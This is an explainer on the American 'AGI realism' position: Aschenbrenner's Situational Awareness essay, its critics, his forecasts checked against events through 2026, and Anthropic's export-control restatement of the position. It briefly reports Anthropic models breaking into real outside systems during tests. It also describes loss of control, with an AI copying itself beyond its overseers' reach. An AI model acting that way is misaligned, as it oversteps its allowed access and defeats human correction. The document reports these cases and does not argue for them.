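# AGI realism: the argument that the United States must lead in advanced AI and make it safe

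## The terms, the authors and the setting of the debate

AGI realism is a position in the American debate over advanced artificial intelligence. Its supporters expect AI far more capable than humans within years. They regard it as a matter of national security, and they want the United States to build it before China does and to be careful about the dangers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, coined the name in June 2024 in *Parting Thoughts*, the last chapter of his online essay *Situational Awareness*. He presents the position as a "third way" between people who want to halt AI development and people who want to speed it up and dismiss the risks.

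### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. A single system that could do both an accountant's and a programmer's work would count, but a chess program would not, however well it played. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, complains that definitions are "all over the map". Some authors mean a machine that matches people, some mean one that exceeds them at everything, and some care only about economically useful work. Two forecasters who both expect AGI in three years may therefore be predicting different things.

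Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in almost every field. The best chess programs already beat every human player, and a superintelligence would outperform people by a similar margin in weapons design and scientific research as well. Many leaders of the top AI companies trust "scaling laws", the observation that models improve predictably as developers enlarge them and give them more data and computing power. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if this pattern holds.

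The usual explanation of how AGI would lead to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, also called recursive self-improvement, in which AI capability rises rapidly because AI does the research that improves AI. A mild form is already ordinary practice. Developers at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, use the company's model Claude to help write software for later versions of Claude. An explosion would require AI to do this work without any human involvement, which Lindsay calls "a big if".

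Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. One standard method is to have people rate a model's answers and then train the model toward the answers they prefer. This works as long as the raters can judge what they see. A person can tell whether a summary of a news article is accurate, but nobody could check by eye a million lines of code from a system that programs better than anyone alive. If alignment fails badly enough, it could lead to loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, for example because it has copied itself onto computers they cannot find. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats loss of control as a separate danger of international competition, less familiar than the danger that shifts in power lead to war.

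Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Training a single large model may take tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for months. Governments care about compute because chips are physical goods that a state can stop at a border, and only a few companies can make the best ones. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips, and of the machines that make them, to China and some other countries through rules called export controls. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule against remote access, in which Chinese companies get round these controls by using restricted chips in data centres abroad instead of importing them.

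AI capabilities can also spread between countries without any shipment of chips. One way is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. A company might put millions of questions to a competitor's chatbot and train its own model on the answers, at far lower cost than reaching the same level alone. Another way is through open-weight models, which anyone can download because their developers have published the weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. A well-known example is R1, which the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released in January 2025. Once copies are in circulation, the developer cannot recall them.

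### Aschenbrenner and the reception of his essay

Goldman (2025) describes Aschenbrenner's career in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy...*. Aschenbrenner was born in Germany to two doctors, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated as valedictorian at 19. He helped found the university's chapter of effective altruism, a philosophical movement whose members try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The movement has had much influence on research into AI risk. He then worked at the FTX Future Fund, a charity of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, until it closed when Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in November 2022. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves.

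OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. Aschenbrenner said he had sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures, which he called normal practice at the company. He said the real reason was an earlier memo in which he described OpenAI's defences against theft by foreign actors as "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure. The essay repeatedly returns to the same concern, arguing that a foreign government could easily steal an American laboratory's work.

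Aschenbrenner published the 165-page *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* two months after his dismissal. AI safety researchers use "situational awareness" to mean a model's recognition of its own circumstances, which they consider a hazard, but Aschenbrenner meant an awareness that he found missing among governments and investors. Much of the text extrapolates from past trends. The Axios article *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* highlighted for general readers his forecast that by 2027 models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher, and his warning that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months.

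The essay reached readers well beyond the AI field. Ivanka Trump praised it on social media, and policymakers and national security officials passed it around. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, called it "one of the most extraordinary documents I've ever read" and imagined a general reading it and deciding to act. A specialist in AI governance whom Goldman interviewed admired the presentation more than the ideas, which were already common wisdom inside the leading laboratories.

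AI safety researchers were more divided. Some agreed with most of the predictions and welcomed the publicity. Many others felt betrayed because they thought Aschenbrenner, who came from their own circles, had turned arguments for caution into a pitch to investors. One former strategist in the effective altruism movement objected that talk of a race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". Aaronson worried that people in Washington who wanted AI at top speed would cite the essay whether or not Aschenbrenner agreed with them.

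The complaint about investors has some basis. Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, at the same time as the essay, and Axios warned its readers in 2024 that he was not a disinterested party. The fund borrowed heavily to buy chip and data-centre stocks. When those stocks fell in July 2026, he had to sell most of its public holdings to the investment firm Citadel to repay the lenders. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, puts the fund's capital at $45 billion before the crisis and $10 billion after it. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, drawing on the *Financial Times*, gives the earlier figure only as more than $20 billion. The fund kept a stake in Anthropic worth an estimated $5 billion. Roytburg's title refers to Aschenbrenner's wedding to Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive.

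These interests are a reason to check Aschenbrenner's forecasts against other evidence, but not to dismiss them. Neither the fund's early gains nor its near collapse showed whether he was right about superintelligence. An investor who borrows three or four dollars for each dollar of capital can be right about a trend and still go bankrupt.

### Two meanings of "realism"

Scholars of international relations had for decades used "realism" in a different sense, to mean the view that states seek security under anarchy. By "anarchy" they mean only that no authority above states can make and enforce rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* traces the tradition back to Thucydides, who thought the real cause of the Peloponnesian War was Sparta's fear of growing Athenian power. Realists argue that without a higher authority, each state must look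 after its own survival. It cannot be sure what the others intend, so it builds up its strength or finds allies.

Kenneth Waltz, who gave the theory its modern form in 1979, compared states to firms in a market. States have different governments and ideologies, but the pressure to survive makes them behave similarly. It also limits how far they cooperate, since each fears that the other will gain more from any bargain. One consequence is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel threatened and arm in turn. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI and explains competition between states by their need for security, even if none of them wants to dominate.

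Aschenbrenner uses "AGI realism" to mean taking both the power and the danger of superintelligence seriously. He thinks each of the rival camps gets only half of this right. He credits the "doomers", his word for people who expect catastrophe, with seeing AGI coming early, but he finds their proposals unworkable and thinks they give too little attention to authoritarian governments. He agrees with the "e/accs", short for effective accelerationists, that progress must continue, but thinks that by playing down the risks they end up expecting little more than "cool chatbots".

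AGI realists and academic realists both doubt how far rival states will restrain themselves, but they disagree about how much it matters what kind of state holds power. Aschenbrenner's case depends on the kind of state, since he believes liberty would not survive if Xi Jinping's China reached AGI first. Waltz thought a state's form of government explained little about its conduct abroad, and Hans Morgenthau, the best-known of the older realists, advised states to stay out of ideological crusades. On this point AGI realism is closer to liberal internationalism, the tradition that academic realists usually argue against.

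A theoretical realist has grounds to doubt the plan itself. AGI realists want one country to gain a commanding lead and then set safety terms for the rest. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz judged a world with a single dominant power to be the "least durable" arrangement. Such powers take on too many tasks abroad and wear themselves down. Even when they show restraint, weaker states worry about what they will do later, and so arm or combine against them, as others did against Louis XIV and Napoleon. Good American intentions would not prevent this, because the strong define "peace" and "justice" to suit themselves. If superintelligence promised more power than any state has ever held, the resistance should be stronger than any in the historical record.

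Political scientists disagree about whether a single dominant power keeps the peace. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that the American lead after the Cold War was too large for anyone to challenge for decades, and that this would keep the peace. Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, accepts that great powers cannot fight each other when only one exists, but points out that the United States had been at war for thirteen of the twenty-two years since the Cold War ended. He adds that if the dominant state grows strong enough to control how all the others behave abroad, anarchy is over and a theory about balances of power no longer applies. This limit matters for AI because *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes such a passage "from anarchy to hierarchy".

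An AGI realist can therefore answer that superintelligence would make its owner too powerful for any coalition to counter. That may be true, but it requires a nearly total advantage. The answer doesn't address the period before the advantage is complete, and the realist objection is strongest then because rivals can see what is coming and can still act.

### The parties, and AI in late 2026

As of December 2026, the most capable models on public sale come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with the best Chinese models some months behind. These systems often complete, on their own, programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

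This has made some of the early scepticism look dated. Axios reported in 2024 that most experts did not expect AGI to develop from the chatbots of the time, and as late as November 2025 Lindsay rated the chance of AGI by 2041 at "approximately zero". Lindsay set a high standard for AGI, a single system that is better than people in all areas, and no system has met it. But readers can no longer dismiss the whole debate on the ground that the technology does not work.

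The administration of President Donald Trump wants American companies to stay ahead of China and has so far preferred voluntary commitments to binding rules. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. The frontier companies, which build the most capable models, both sell the technology and warn about it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favours what he calls an "entente", in which the United States and its allies gain and keep the lead.

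Campaigners for a pause reject that strategy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for longer than almost anyone, wants an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large new training runs. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the entente would damage American security, regardless of its ethics.

Scholars of US–China relations ask what either government could do with AGI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, stresses that the winner of the race to AGI would still have to convert the technology into wealth and influence, and might fail. Arms-control and security scholars study how the competition could lead to war and what agreements might prevent it. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers by several of these scholars, who disagree about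 whether the greatest danger lies in the uncertain years before anyone has AGI.

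## The original case for AGI realism

Aschenbrenner reduces AGI realism to three tenets: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and "we need to not screw it up". In *Situational Awareness*, he ties the first two, which alone sound like a call to race China, to the third because he thinks only a country well ahead of its rivals would have time to be careful. Someone can accept the early premises of his argument and still reject its conclusion.

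### From trend lines to weapons

Aschenbrenner starts with the speed of progress. In the chapter *I. From GPT-4 to AGI* he counts tenfold increases in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of the algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result with a tenth of the computing power counts as one tenfold step. He estimated that hardware and algorithms had each been adding half a step a year, roughly a tripling. From GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023 the total was 4.5 to 6 steps, and he compared the change to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. For the four years to the end of 2027 he expected two or three more steps from larger clusters of chips and one to three from algorithms. His best guess was five steps in total, a 100,000-fold increase.

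He added a further source of gains that he called "unhobbling", which means removing obvious handicaps, for instance by letting a model use a computer or think through a problem before it answers. If another jump of the same size brought a similar gain in ability, models could by 2027 do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer, which is his working definition of AGI. Millions of copies of such a model might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, leading to superintelligence by 2030. He conceded that labs were running out of internet text to train on and that there was "a very real chance things stall out".

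Aschenbrenner thinks those automated researchers, if set to work on weapons, could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a few decades' difference in technology can do. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers, though an attacker would normally want three to five times the defender's strength. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in guided munitions, sensors, tank sights and early stealth aircraft.

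A century of progress in a decade means ten years of progress every year, so a country two or three years ahead would have about the same advantage as the coalition had over Iraq. Aschenbrenner also mentions a one-year lead, which at that rate would be worth only ten years of progress. He claims that the leader could disarm a nuclear power by finding its submarines, sabotaging its missiles with tiny drones and building interceptors by the thousand. Many strategists dispute this. He was more guarded in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast interview with Patel from June 2024. There he was "pretty confident" about a two-year lead if the leader also had the robots to turn designs into weapons, and less sure how much sooner the advantage would come. His premise therefore depends on an industrial boom as well as a scientific one.

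### Permanent dictatorship

Superintelligence would also remove the usual checks on a tyrant at home. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or join a coup. *Situational Awareness* describes robotic forces that obey one leader, AI systems that assess every citizen for dissent, and lie detection that almost never fails. A ruler with all of these could stay in power permanently.

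Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are. A free society can discover that it was wrong and change course, but a permanent dictatorship would lock in one party's answers. This worry does not depend on Western values being superior, so even a reader with a low opinion of American government can accept it, which makes it more persuasive than his rhetoric about the torch of liberty. It also applies to an American who held the same power, and Aschenbrenner admits that anyone would find the temptation hard to resist. He cites China's detention of a million Uyghurs, its suppression of Hong Kong and Xi's rule for life, but grants that he does not know what the Communist Party intends.

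### How China could compete

The case for haste depends on China being able to compete. In 2024 Aschenbrenner judged the best Chinese models to be as good as those of second-tier American laboratories, and he thought export controls had made many people complacent. He pointed out that China could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, a standard AI chip of the early 2020s. For the same performance, Huawei's version cost perhaps two or three times as much as current Nvidia chips.

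By his figures, that handicap is smaller than it looks. Manufacturing, including memory and packaging, accounts for less than 20 per cent of what Nvidia charges for a chip, and chips account for 50 to 60 per cent of the cost of a data centre. Tripling manufacturing costs alone would therefore raise the cost of a data centre by less than a quarter. Electricity would be the tighter limit. He expected the largest cluster eventually to cost a trillion dollars and draw 100 gigawatts. China had added roughly as much generating capacity over the previous decade as the United States has in total.

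America's advantage lay in algorithms. Aschenbrenner thought that within a few years it could be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger if the laboratories kept their methods secret, but he did not think they would. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he writes that thousands of employees have access to important secrets with hardly any background checks. According to an American indictment, a Google employee got AI code out of the company by pasting it into a note-taking app and saving the notes as PDFs. Aschenbrenner thought Google DeepMind might have the best security of the laboratories, but it placed itself at level 0 on a scale where level 4 is the minimum for any chance against a determined effort by the most capable states.

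Aschenbrenner cites a precedent from 1940 for keeping research secret. The physicist Enrico Fermi had found that graphite would work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor, and his colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly and had no correct figure to check theirs against. They turned to heavy water instead, a mistake that Aschenbrenner says doomed their bomb project.

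Patel drew on the same history to object that inventors often reach the same idea at about the same time because it is the obvious next step, so secrecy might gain only a few months. Aschenbrenner replied that America had much better scientists and would be two years ahead if it kept its secrets. He gave no evidence for the two-year figure, though the rest of his plan depends heavily on it.

A thief could also steal the model itself, since its weights are just a large file. A country that copied the weights of an automated AI researcher could immediately start its own intelligence explosion, however far behind it had been. Aschenbrenner says this scenario worries him more than any other.

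### The two-year lead

Aschenbrenner accepts that nobody knows how to control AI systems far smarter than people. He expects the hardest decisions to come in the middle of the intelligence explosion. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he imagines officials who get ambiguous results from alignment tests and must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as spies report that China has stolen the weights. He thinks they would almost certainly go ahead with the run because their rival is so close.

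His usual example elsewhere is a delay of six months. If the leader stopped for that long while the follower kept its old pace, a country with a 24-month lead would still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind. The table applies the same delay to the other leads he discusses.

| Lead before the delay | Position after six months |
|---|---|
| 24 months | 18 months ahead |
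| 12 months | 6 months ahead |
| 6 months | level |
| 3 months | 3 months behind |
| 2 months | 4 months behind |

Aschenbrenner calls giving up part of a lead in this way "cashing in". He also suggests that the leader could keep working on new capabilities but move a large share of its computing power from them to alignment research. If progress were proportional to computing power, giving half of it to alignment for a year would use up the same six months of the lead.

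The subtraction holds only while the follower cannot copy the leader's work. In *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 reply, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that if China can steal the weights, the race is always potentially close, and there is no point in going faster on software until the theft can be prevented. Aschenbrenner largely agrees, which is why he puts security ahead of almost everything else.

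Aschenbrenner told Patel that a year during the intelligence explosion might separate a roughly human-level system from a vastly superhuman one. Being four months behind at that point could matter more than being two years behind today. The fear of falling behind would therefore be greatest just when he wants the leader to slow down, and a government with an 18-month lead might still refuse to give up any of it.

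The six months is the weakest number, because it is only an illustration and he has no estimate of how long solving alignment would take. A two-year lead would be ample if it took six months, but no lead he thinks possible would be enough if it took five years. The two years must also cover the other uses he lists, such as building defences against new weapons and giving officials time to think. Mowshowitz calls him "dangerously wrong and overly optimistic" about alignment and says the plan depends so heavily on this optimism that some measures meant to help could do harm.

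Mowshowitz also questions the assumption that China would be more reckless than the United States. Aschenbrenner may be right about that, but he offers little evidence, and if he is wrong, an American victory would do less for safety than he supposes.

### The offer to China

Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty while the race is close, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by breaking it. He wants America to negotiate an end to the race once both governments can see that America and its allies will win. At that point China would have no better option than to bargain, and America would still want a deal, since a desperate rival might attack American data centres.

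Aschenbrenner gives the fullest account of the terms in his interview with Patel. The United States would promise not to use superintelligence against China or interfere in its affairs, and would share the economic benefits. The two sides would agree on a ratio for how much computing power each could hold, and would use AI systems to check on each other. China would also get its "slice of the galaxy", which Aschenbrenner seems to have meant literally. He compares the arrangement to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s programme in which the United States offered other countries civilian nuclear technology.

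Such a promise is hard to believe from a country that could soon break it with impunity. When Patel raised the point, Aschenbrenner answered that AI systems would help to enforce the deal. Patel also asked why China would do nothing before the offer, when it could invade Taiwan or bomb a data centre in Arizona. Aschenbrenner said that America would probably have to protect its data centres with the threat of nuclear retaliation, as it had protected West Berlin, which he called "a terrible option". His answer suggests that the period before the offer might be the most dangerous part of the plan, even for a country with a two-year lead.

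### What he asks for

Aschenbrenner's requests to the government and the laboratories follow from these premises:

- Laboratories should lock down their secrets and weights. He wants data centres with no connection to outside networks and military-grade guards, research staff with security clearances who work in secure rooms, a rule that several people must approve any code before it runs, and constant test attacks by the National Security Agency.
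- Companies should build the largest computing clusters in the United States. Gulf monarchies offer easy money and power, but they could seize the machines or copy what runs on them.
- America should rapidly expand its electricity supply, mainly with natural gas, and clear away the permitting rules that delay new plants.
- AI laboratories should work with the armed forces and intelligence agencies, first of all on defences against the new weapons he expects.
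- The democracies should pool their efforts. Britain would bring Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea their place in the chip supply chain, and other NATO members their industry. His model is the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt combined their work on the atomic bomb.
- The coalition should then create and enforce a nonproliferation regime. Other countries, including non-democracies, would receive the peaceful benefits and a promise against attack, and in return would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules.

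Aschenbrenner expects all this to come together in a government-led project, because he thinks no start-up could keep out Chinese spies or hold such power responsibly. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach points out that this fits oddly with Aschenbrenner's professed faith in private enterprise, and calls the proposal the "largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history". Aschenbrenner had in mind a looser arrangement than nationalisation, closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing.

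He considers his request for security the most urgent, and laboratories are far from meeting it. Specialists use a five-level scale from RAND, whose top level is meant to withstand the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. In the talk *Security*, a co-leader of a task force on that level said it aims to make such security an option for American laboratories within three years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists over 50 participants, including laboratory decision-makers and data-centre operators, who are still working on a technical roadmap. Securing the site itself would not be enough. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that components from existing supply chains could carry Chinese sabotage into the data centres, and that moving those supply chains to the United States would take years.

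*Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that security measures strong enough to stop state attackers would also greatly slow down research, on safety as well as on capabilities. Aschenbrenner answers in *Lock Down the Labs* that it is better to move at 90 per cent of full speed and keep a lead than to move at full speed and lose everything to theft. This is convincing as an argument about the national interest. But as he recognises, no single company gains from being the first to slow down by a tenth, so he turns to the government.

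### Doomers and accelerationists

Aschenbrenner's descriptions of his opponents are harsher than his arguments against them. In *Situational Awareness*, he writes that the "doomers" have grown "untethered from the empirical realities of deep learning" and make "rabid claims of 99% odds of doom". He calls the accelerationists "a sham" and says they want to build small businesses on top of other companies' models and take money from dictators. He says the smartest people in the field have converged on his view, but he names none of them.

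The charge of certainty applies to some people who want a pause, but not to many others. The organiser of a reading group, who wrote *Retrospective Book Review* in autumn 2025, is sympathetic to stopping AGI development, but he thinks that progress might soon level off and that nobody should pretend to know whether it will. He thinks a serious chance of catastrophe is reason enough to stop. Aschenbrenner's complaint that doomers ignore authoritarian governments is also too broad. Yudkowsky's proposed moratorium may be unworkable, but he made it worldwide so that it would bind China.

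Aschenbrenner is also closer to the doomers than his tone suggests. He agrees that people cannot yet control a superintelligence and that developers may need to stop at a critical moment. He disagrees with them about how hard the problem is and whether anyone could halt development before then. The reviewer is not reassured, because Aschenbrenner concedes that an alignment failure during the intelligence explosion could be catastrophic but seems to assume that developers will recognise the danger and shift most of their resources to alignment.

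Aschenbrenner's charge that accelerationists underrate AI fits those who expect only better chatbots. But the same reviewer notes that others expect machines to surpass humanity and welcome it, so they are hardly denying AGI. Some accelerationists also take China seriously. Aschenbrenner's own chapter on espionage quotes at length the investor Marc Andreessen, one of the best-known advocates of acceleration, who assumed that China was downloading American AI research every night.

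### His forecasts against the record

Unlike most writers on the subject, Aschenbrenner (2024) gave dates for his forecasts. He acknowledged in his introduction that he and those who shared his expectations might turn out to be "an odd footnote in history". As of December 2026, many of those dates are still in the future, but there is enough evidence to judge some of the forecasts and to see whether others are on track.

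In August 2024 the forecast of AGI by 2027 looked reckless to many informed readers. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) argued that language models could not reason and only matched patterns in their training data. His best evidence was a set of abstract visual puzzles called ARC, on which the top model scored 43 per cent and people averaged 84. He added that GPT-4 never got above 10 per cent on arithmetic with five-digit numbers. He also warned that good training data might run out by about 2028, and that nobody knew how to eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. In a survey he cited, AI researchers thought work like their own would not have an even chance of being automated until 2060.

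The argument about reasoning was soon out of date. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 per cent on ARC, using a great deal of computing power. It relied on the kind of extended thinking that Aschenbrenner had listed under unhobbling and that Kannegieter had doubted would help. Aschenbrenner had also forecast that models would beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026, and in mathematics they have. In May 2026 The Decoder reported, in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, that an OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős.

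Kannegieter's worry about hallucinations has held up better. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found in November 2026 that OpenAI's newest flagship guessed on 59 per cent of the questions it could not answer correctly. Some of Google's models guess far less often, which suggests that hallucination is no longer a fixed feature of the technology, as he thought it was. His point about policy also still holds. If AGI is ten years away instead of three, governments have time for research and diplomacy, and drastic measures to win a race are harder to justify.

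AGI in Aschenbrenner's sense has not arrived, though his forecast runs to the end of 2027. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that its agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. That is fast progress, but an AI researcher's job consists of much longer projects. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a few months after his date. He also wrote that the same systems would be able to automate practically all work that people can do remotely, which most outsiders expect decades later than he does. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) asked experts when AI would beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it does so this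 century, and the median answer was 2050.

Progress has also come in a somewhat different way than Aschenbrenner expected. He thought it very likely that training runs would use 100 times GPT-4's computing power by the end of 2027. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which is at most about 12 times Aschenbrenner's figure for GPT-4. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent gains. A year earlier, *Retrospective Book Review* had asked whether Aschenbrenner would deserve credit if the jump in ability came on time but almost all of it came from unhobbling. He would deserve credit for the date. But in his warning about China, he assumed that enormous clusters would decide the race. If algorithms matter more than he assumed,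 the secrecy he asked for is also more important.

His revenue forecast was, if anything, cautious. He expected AI to bring big technology companies more than $100 billion a year by 2025 or 2026. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in one quarter, about 93 per cent of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). Nvidia's revenue measures what companies spend on building AI, which could still exceed what their customers will ever pay for it.

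The prediction about theft is the hardest to score. Aschenbrenner expected key breakthroughs to leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. *America's Superintelligence Project* says as a fact that China has penetrated the leading laboratories, and that other powers probably have too. No public evidence shows that a stolen breakthrough helped a Chinese laboratory catch up with the American ones. The secrets Aschenbrenner worried about most concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and DeepSeek was using it to train a reasoning model by January 2025. That could reflect theft, distillation or the parallel invention that Patel described. The forecast deserves little credit, because the public evidence would look much the same whether or not it came true, but it could still be right, since successful spying would leave this sort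 of record.

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and some form of government AGI project to follow by 2027 or 2028. He thought frightening demonstrations, such as AI autonomously hacking critical systems, would help bring the project about. Something like this has now happened. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during tests. The official response so far is much milder than he foresaw, and the laboratories remain separate private companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

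Mowshowitz had doubted this part of the story from the start. He wrote in 2024 that governments might never recognize the importance of AGI, and that even if they did, noticing a problem is very different from treating it as the only one that matters. Aschenbrenner compared the change he expected to the spring of 2020, when Congress went from indifference to spending more than a tenth of national income on Covid within weeks. Such a sudden reversal would be hard to see coming, and his forecast has two years left.

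## How the position was restated in 2025 and 2026

Aschenbrenner wanted a government-led project to build superintelligence. Over the next two years, Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar case but relied on export controls instead of a government-led project. They kept his main reason for wanting a lead, that a country well ahead of its rivals can take the time to be careful. Others kept the goal of American leadership but doubted that America could win a race to AGI.

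### Why an even race is the dangerous case

AI safety researchers, including Amodei, had warned for years about the dangers of a race. Early in 2025 Jordan Schneider, who hosts the podcast ChinaTalk, asked Amodei how he had come to support export controls after those warnings. Amodei answered that the two views "aren't really opposed" and that he had long held both.

Amodei fears a race between equals. If the two countries are level at every stage, he argues, each has good economic and military reasons to continue, and only very strong evidence of danger would stop them. A close race also makes it harder to pass safety laws in America, because opponents argue that China will jump ahead if America slows itself down. Amodei called this argument "absolutely correct" and concluded that America needs a lead over China before it can adopt such laws without falling behind.

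A country can stay ahead by going faster or by holding its rival back. Going faster leaves less time to be careful. Amodei prefers withholding chips from China because it widens the gap without taking away that time, though he expects America to need some of both. Like Aschenbrenner, he gave the example of a two-year lead, which would let America spend six months making its systems safe. He was more tentative than Aschenbrenner, and told Schneider that the approach "may be futile".

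Anthropic also competes with OpenAI and Google, but Amodei says Chinese competitors are different because one law can bind all the American companies, whereas nobody can impose a law on both the United States and China. He still favoured talks with Beijing and guessed that treaties or shared goals might make AI 10 per cent safer. He said anything stronger would need compelling evidence that AI threatened every country, and he told people who want a pause that producing this evidence was their "number one task".

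This answer works only if America passes the law. Until then, a company that stopped to run more tests would still lose ground to its American competitors. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, writes that AI executives often cite China as the reason they cannot slow down, although the strongest pressure seems to come from one another. If she is right, a longer lead over China would relieve only part of the pressure on these companies.

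In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that DeepSeek's R1 made chip controls more important, though many people had taken it as proof that the controls had failed. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year, so DeepSeek's low costs were roughly what one would expect. Companies spend such savings on training smarter models, so the demand for chips keeps growing. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

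American companies would have those chips. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and money to military uses. If China did not have them, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time. Because AI can help to build better AI, America and its allies might then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Smuggling did not change his view because, he wrote, smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but could hardly hide a hundred billion dollars' worth.

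In the interview, Amodei says he would use a quarter of the lead for safety, and in the essay he hopes the lead will grow by itself. These aims are hard to combine, because a leader that pauses while AI is speeding up AI research gives up some of the growth that would make its advantage last.

### A lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published that May, turned this reasoning into a programme. It describes two possible versions of 2028, by which time the company expects AI to have become a "country of geniuses in a data center".

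In the first scenario, Washington has tightened its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the gap is still growing. When American laboratories release a major advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to set rules for AI and strengthen their cyber defences. The lead attracts allies and scientists and gives Washington more bargaining power with Beijing.

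In the second scenario, Washington has left the gaps open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI in its economy and armed forces faster than America does. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, adequate AI to much of the world from their own data centres, and Chinese military hackers have gained deeper access to other countries' infrastructure.

The gap in the second scenario is close to the one that existed when Anthropic published the paper. Anthropic put the American lead in May 2026 at several months or more. China would only have to keep pace with the United States for the second scenario to come about.

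The company divides the competition into four fronts:

- intelligence, meaning who has the most capable models
- domestic adoption, meaning who makes best use of AI in business and government
- global distribution, meaning whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on
- resilience, meaning who stays politically stable while AI changes the economy.

Anthropic considers model intelligence the most important factor because better models also help win customers. But it warns that China could make up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply. It says little about resilience.

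It also objects to the word "race", predicting no finish line at which one side wins for good. Aschenbrenner expected something like a finish line, a point at which China would see that it had lost and agree to bargain. Without such a point, a government will find it harder to decide when it can safely give up part of its lead.

Anthropic makes three requests of policymakers:

- Close the loopholes in export controls. It wants more money for enforcement against smuggling, limits on Chinese companies' use of restricted chips in foreign data centres, which export law did not cover when the paper appeared, and tighter rules on chipmaking equipment.
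- Stop Chinese laboratories from copying American models by distillation. Congress could make clear that the practice is illegal, and American laboratories could share information about attempts with each other and with the government.
- Promote exports of American AI, so that other countries build on American chips and models before Chinese companies can offer theirs.

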